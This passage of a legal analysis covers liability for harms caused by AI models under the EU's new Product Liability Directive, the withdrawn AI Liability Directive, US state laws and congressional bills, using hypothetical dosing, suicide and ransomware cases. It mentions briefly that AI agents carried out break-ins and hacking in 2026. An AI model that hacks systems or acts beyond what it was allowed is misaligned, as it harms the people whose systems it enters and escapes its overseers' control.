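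The presumption of causation could matter even more when a family blames a chatbot for a suicide. In an American court, the lack of good studies hurts the family. In Europe, if the family had established that the chatbot was defective because it encouraged self-harm, the developer would need evidence that the user would probably have died anyway. That goes beyond the old law. In *W and Others v Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), which concerned a man who developed multiple sclerosis soon after a hepatitis B vaccination, the EU's Court of Justice allowed national judges to infer causation from circumstantial evidence without a scientific consensus, but not to presume it automatically from a fixed list of facts.

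### What the developer can still argue

Article 11 lists defences that the developer has to prove, including that the defect probably did not exist when the product entered the market. This defence fails if the defect comes from software, or the lack of a safety update, within the manufacturer's control. A developer that hosts its model clearly has that control. A developer of downloadable weights can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. If judges decide that this is not control, developers will again face less liability for the riskier kind of release.

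As the maker of a component, the developer is also not liable if the assistant's defect is attributable to the assistant's design or to the integrator's instructions. This defence holds if the integrator chose unrepresentative training records that caused the defect.

The development-risk defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. It should fail in the clinic case, since careful competitors already run tests for such faults. It would succeed more often for the unpredictable behaviour that worries Weil, so the directive stops short of the strict liability he wants. For a hosted model, the relevant knowledge includes whatever researchers discover while the developer still controls the model. Member states have some freedom to remove this defence. According to Reed Smith, Finland excludes it, while Germany keeps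 it except for genetically engineered products.

### Losses the directive leaves out

Only natural persons can claim under the directive, although an insurer that has paid a victim can take over the victim's claim. Hugging Face, as a company, could not have used it against OpenAI. Victims can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. The directive does not cover purely financial loss, so someone tricked by an AI agent into sending money could not claim. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product enters the market, or after 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear.

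Article 2 excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes weights for research should be exempt, but a company that releases them for free may not be, since the directive treats free supply in the course of business as commercial. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, expects a free tool on a company's website to be covered by the directive, but admits some doubt. According to the preamble, an integrator that builds the university's weights into a commercial product is liable for defects in the weights.

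The directive also reaches further than American product liability by covering a product that a company makes for its own use and first uses commercially in the EU, even if nobody buys it. It could therefore cover Ramakrishnan's example of an in-house sales agent that confirms a stranger's delusions.

A developer might also argue that bad advice is not a defect. A columnist in an Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. In *Krone* (2021), the Court of Justice held that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot that describes a home remedy is fairly similar to that column, but a dosing assistant is not, because its whole purpose is to calculate the dose.

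The family in the ransomware case gains least. They are natural persons and a death is covered, but article 10 contains no presumption about whose model the criminal used. Article 9 would help them more if a court found a one-in-four suspicion of each developer plausible enough to order all of them to search their logs. The family would also have to show that a model that helps a criminal is defective. The criminal's part in the death might not reduce a developer's liability, since the preamble's example of a third party whose act has no such effect is a hacker who exploits a product's security flaw.

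### An uneven start

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt their laws, and several will miss the deadline. In late summer Reed Smith counted only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished, and found no known public progress in five countries, including Spain and Greece. Germany promulgated its law on 27 October. According to Januschewsky, Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December.

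The EU has kept the new directive's start date, except for a correction in May 2026 that brought it forward by a day. The correction closed a small gap, because under the original wording neither the old directive nor the new one covered products released on 9 December itself. In a country that has not passed a law implementing the new directive, a patient cannot enforce it directly against a private company. Judges there must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and if that fails, the patient may be able to claim compensation from the state.

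Models released before the start date remain under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update after that date may bring an older product under the new ones. Developers that host their models update them frequently, so they face more of this risk than developers that leave old weights online unchanged.

National laws will also differ, although article 3 generally forbids member states to be stricter or more lenient than the directive. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Sweden and Finland dropped the word "excessive" from their drafts, so lesser difficulties might be enough for the presumption in article 10(4). The report also describes complaints from the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, that the presumptions rest on vague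 standards. The complaint is fair, since the result in the 60 percent example depends on how a judge interprets "likely". But the "substantial factor" test that American jurors have applied for decades is no clearer.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on carelessness. It addressed careless-aspect causation directly. A claimant would have had to show that:

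1. the defendant carelessly broke a legal duty meant to prevent this kind of harm;
2. the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced what the AI system produced or failed to produce;
3. that output or failure caused the harm.

The court would then have presumed that the breach caused the output, unless the defendant rebutted that presumption. For AI systems that EU law does not classify as high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court considered causation excessively difficult to prove.

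The clinic patient could have used this presumption only if skipping the medical tests broke a legal duty, and it is uncertain whether it would for a general-purpose model. If it did, she would have needed to show only that the omission was reasonably likely to have influenced the dose. The proposal would have mattered more to claimants whom the Product Liability Directive does not help, such as businesses with a negligence claim under national law.

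The Commission withdrew the proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025 in a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the European Parliament split over AI liability in October 2026. Socialist and Green members wanted new liability rules, and one Green member wanted them to cover testing and development. A centre-right member replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. Jahangir (2026) links the renewed interest to recent incidents with AI agents in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. The supporters have a point about testing, because the Product Liability Directive does not cover a break-in by a model that nobody has yet sold or used commercially.

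### American state laws

American states have mostly regulated developers without giving victims a new claim. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act is similar. California's AB 316 bars the defence that an AI acted autonomously, but it doesn't create a claim. Companion chatbots are an exception. California allows private claims over them, as do laws that Washington and Oregon passed in 2026.

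| Law | Who can sue under it | Effect on a claim for a distant injury |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | The attorney general; employees, over retaliation for whistleblowing | Published risk assessments can serve as evidence of what a developer foresaw |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The attorney general | Much the same |
| California's SB 243 (since January 2026) | A person whom a violation injures, against the chatbot's operator | At least $1,000 per violation, but the victim must prove that the violation caused an injury |
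| Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act (since January 2026) | The attorney general | Protects a company from enforcement if someone else used its system in a prohibited way |

A victim might still use SB 53 indirectly, because in many states breaking a safety statute can establish carelessness if the statute exists to prevent the kind of injury the victim suffered. But SB 53 concerns catastrophes with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, so neither running case fits. The victim would also have to prove that the violation caused the harm, which would be difficult if the violation was failing to file a report, since that rarely injures anyone by itself.

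SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than another foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A court that borrowed this rule would let a developer argue that the criminal could have found the information in a textbook, but not that he could have gotten it from a competitor's model.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 attributed harm caused by a criminal to a developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in causing the harm, the crime was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

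### Proposals in Congress

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express warranty or an unreasonably dangerous defect. A company that substantially modified a system would face the same liability as its developer. Plaintiffs would still have to prove proximate cause. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and has not become law.

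Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, another 2025 bill that has not become law, would create a safe harbour for AI developers. A developer would be immune when a professional such as a doctor relies on its model to serve a client, provided the developer had published certain information about the model, including its known failures. The immunity would not cover recklessness. The bill would remove claims like the clinic patient's against the developer. The developer did not know about the dosing fault because it had skipped the tests, so it could have published everything it knew and still kept its immunity.

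The break-ins of summer 2026 led to new bills. Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy want developers and operators of AI agents to be civilly and criminally liable for hacking. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's support for AI regulation as out of step with much of his party and the White House. Representative Lori Trahan released her CLAIM Act only as a draft in October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

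Congress could also override, or preempt, state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. If such a law covered tort claims, the ransomware family would lose however good their evidence was.

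US Senate negotiators were debating a duty on companies to design safe AI products, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. No such override has become law.

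Whether ordinary negligence claims survived an override would depend on its wording. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), a cigarette case, the US Supreme Court held that a ban on state "requirements" could defeat some claims for damages. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a man sued the manufacturer after a boat's propeller killed his wife. A federal statute displaced any state "law or regulation" on boat safety that differed from federal rules, but the court held that these words did not cover his common-law claim. An override of state "AI laws" might therefore displace AB 316 without affecting the clinic patient's negligence claim.

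### The product liability model bill

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a second bill for states to adopt, separate from its strict liability bill for catastrophes. The Act declares frontier models to be products and their developers to be manufacturers. It sets no minimum number of victims, so it could apply to a single overdose.

A developer would stop being the manufacturer only if it proved that someone else had substantially altered the model and that the alteration was the proximate cause of the harm. Routine fine-tuning would not count, nor would any change that the developer should have known its release would enable. The exception would therefore be almost unavailable to developers of downloadable weights, who know that users can remove the safeguards. In the clinic case, the developer would probably remain the manufacturer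 even if the integrator's fine-tuning had made the fault worse.

The bill would make developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable for a defective model, as long as each had proximately caused the harm. When dividing the loss among them, a court would consider what each could have known about the model and how close its actions were to the harm in time and function. Causal distance would thus reduce a developer's final share of the loss, but not the amount the patient could collect from the developer. The bill would also void contracts that require an integrator to indemnify the developer.

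Joint liability is the part of the bill most open to objection. The bill counts any person who "uses" a frontier model as a deployer, so the clinic, the doctor and even an ordinary user could owe the whole loss if the others were bankrupt. Ramakrishnan's concern about the hobbyist who puts a free model in a free app applies here too. A state could avoid this by limiting small deployers to their own share of the loss. The bill would also apply to models released before it took effect. Developers that published weights years ago could not repair or withdraw those models, as they could if they hosted them.

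The bill does less than the European directive to help claimants prove causation. Developers would have to keep records of tests, incidents and the model's behaviour for six years, and a court could draw an adverse inference if they failed to produce them. But that inference would concern whether the model was defective, and the bill does not presume that the defect caused the injury.

It could even bring back careless-aspect causation, because judges would consider the quality of the developer's testing when deciding whether a model was defective. If the clinic patient established a defect mainly by pointing to the skipped tests, the developer could reply, as in a negligence case, that the tests would have changed nothing. The patient would do better to describe the defect as the model's tendency to recommend dangerous doses and use the skipped tests only as supporting evidence.
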